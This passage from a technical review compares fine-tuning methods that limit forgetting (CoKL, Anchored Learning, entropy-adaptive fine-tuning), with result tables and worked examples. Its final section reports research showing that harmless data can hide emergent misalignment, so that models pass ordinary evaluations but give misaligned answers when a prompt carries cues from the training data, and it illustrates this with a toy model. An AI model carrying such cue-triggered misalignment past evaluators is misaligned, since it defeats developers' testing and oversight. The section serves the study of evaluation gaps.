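| Penalty | 0.6B, mathematics / chat | 1.7B, mathematics / chat | 4B, mathematics / chat |
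|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (reverse) KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Imitating old correct answers | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

Forward KL and plain imitation, which both train on the old model's answers, also produce most of the improvement in mathematics. CoKL mainly adds better chat scores, especially in the smallest model. An extra penalty for falling below the reference model's accuracy lowered chat scores by 2 to 8 points without consistently improving mathematics. CoKL also needs a program that can check answers, so it can't protect a behavior such as tone unless someone can define which answers count as correct.

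### Anchored Learning

Anchored Learning, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, uses no old data. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model in the ordinary way and freezes it. The original model then approaches the copy in rounds. In each round it trains toward a target, the anchor, that mixes its current probabilities $p_t$ with the copy's:

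$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,p_t+\alpha\,p_{\rm SFT},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q_t\|p_t)\le\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\rm SFT}\|p_t).$$

The bound follows from the convexity of the KL divergence. The method mixes logits instead of probabilities by default, and a similar bound holds. Suppose α = 1/2, the copy uses a new phrase in 96 percent of its answers, and the original never uses it. If each round reaches its target, the phrase appears in 48, 72, 84, 90 and finally 93 percent of answers.

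The bound limits each step but not the total change. If each round were exact, the model after five rounds would be 1/32 original and 31/32 copy, and further rounds would bring it closer to the copy, which has lost almost all of its other abilities. This calculation covers only the training prompts. On other prompts, the result depends on the path the weights take, so Anchored Learning preserves old abilities through that path rather than through its final target.

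The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems, and MedCalc, which tests medical calculations. "Other tests" is the average score, in percent, on six tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming.

| Method | iGSM | Other tests | MedCalc | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4 | 57.1 | 13.3 | 57.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 1.7 | 57.4 | 2.6 |
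| With a fixed KL penalty | 60.6 | 11.9 | 35.6 | 9.2 |
| With a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 47.8 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 |

According to the abstract, the loss under Anchored Learning was below 5 percent on both tasks, but the table shows 3.8 points for iGSM and 6.0 for MedCalc. Ordinary fine-tuning did so badly here that it is a weak baseline. Anchored Learning lost three to four points less on the other tests than a lower learning rate did. Its advantage was clearer in training on instruction following, where it raised the score from 39.8 to 65.2 percent, compared with 44.9 for the lower learning rate and 69.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

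When Wang and colleagues trained on all three tasks in a row, the anchored model retained much more of the first task, scoring 70 percent on iGSM at the end compared with 33 percent for the model trained with a lower learning rate. It scored slightly lower on the six other tests, with 51.8 compared with 52.3. The method takes about 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning

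Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trace forgetting to particular tokens in the example answers. At these tokens, the model is almost certain of one continuation and the example requires another. They call them confident conflicts. A model's own answers rarely contain such tokens. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) gives each token's loss a weight that depends on the model's uncertainty:

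$$L=-\sum_t \tilde H_t\,\log p(y_t),\qquad \tilde H_t=\frac{\text{entropy of the 20 likeliest tokens}}{\ln 20}.$$

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 98 percent and two others 1 percent each, and the training example uses one of the unlikely ones. EAFT gives that position a weight of 0.04, so it has little effect on training. If the model instead divides its probability evenly among five tokens, the weight is 0.54. EAFT therefore preserves what the model is sure of on the training prompts, without using old data.

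The table gives average scores before training, after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after EAFT. The general tests cover knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

| Model and new task | New task: before / SFT / EAFT | General tests: before / SFT / EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 76.5 / 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 |
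| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 / 73.6 / 73.7 | 86.1 / 81.3 / 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 60.5 / 61.4 / 60.8 | 81.1 / 74.8 / 77.5 |

The 32-billion-weight model provides the best test because it had the most to learn. EAFT kept 21.7 of the 22.7 points that SFT gained and lost only about a third as much as SFT on the general tests. A fixed KL penalty reduced the gain to 9.8 points and did not reduce forgetting. In the three rows for the smaller Qwen3 models, SFT gained only about one point, so these rows are weak evidence of how well EAFT learns. In tool use, EAFT achieved only a third of that small gain.

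Confident conflicts also contain useful information. When Diao and colleagues removed the least uncertain 15 percent of tokens entirely, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score fell to 65.6, below its level before training. They also note that EAFT preserves confident mistakes and makes it harder to correct outdated facts. For the same reason, it is a poor choice for changing a habit the model follows confidently.

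### Forgetting less and learning less

A method can reduce forgetting without producing a better model. Liu and colleagues modify reinforcement learning to draw prompts less often, and give them less influence, when the advantages of their sampled answers vary widely. On their eight tasks, these changes reduced average forgetting from 6.5 to 1.3 points. The modified method's final average was 59.4, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning finished at 60.1 despite losing 10.5 points, because it had initially learned each task much better.

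One run per method also shows only one point on the trade-off between learning and forgetting. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the fine-tuning learning rate and compared the best trade-offs. For models with 60 million weights fine-tuned on mathematics, pretraining with the optimizer Muon gave a better trade-off than AdamW at 2.4 billion pretraining tokens, but a worse one with more data. Muon had the lower pretraining loss throughout, so pretraining loss did not predict which model would have the better trade-off.

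### Behaviors that no penalty or test covers

The main experiments on CoKL, Anchored Learning and EAFT tested abilities such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, but not refusals or calibration. These methods may also protect refusals and calibration, because they limit changes to weights that many behaviors share. But any such protection is indirect, and developers can't tell whether a behavior was preserved unless they test for it.

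Even a test can miss a change in unmentioned behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing harmless data into misaligned training data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterward, can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. The models pass typical evaluations but give misaligned answers when a prompt contains cues from the misaligned training data.

A model with two weights can behave this way. Let the log-odds of a misaligned answer be a + ck, where k is 1 if the prompt resembles the harmful data and 0 otherwise. The model starts with a = −4 and c = 0, and the harmful data require log-odds of 2 when k = 1. The nearest solution is:

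| Training data | a | c | Misaligned, ordinary prompts | Misaligned, prompts with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | −1 | 3 | 27% | 88% |
| Harmful, plus harmless examples that keep a at −4 | −4 | 6 | 2% | 88% |

The harmless examples protect ordinary prompts by doubling the change in c, and an evaluation without cues would not detect it.

Protecting one behavior can also cause a larger change in another, as happened in the earlier linear example when a second training input had to keep its old output.
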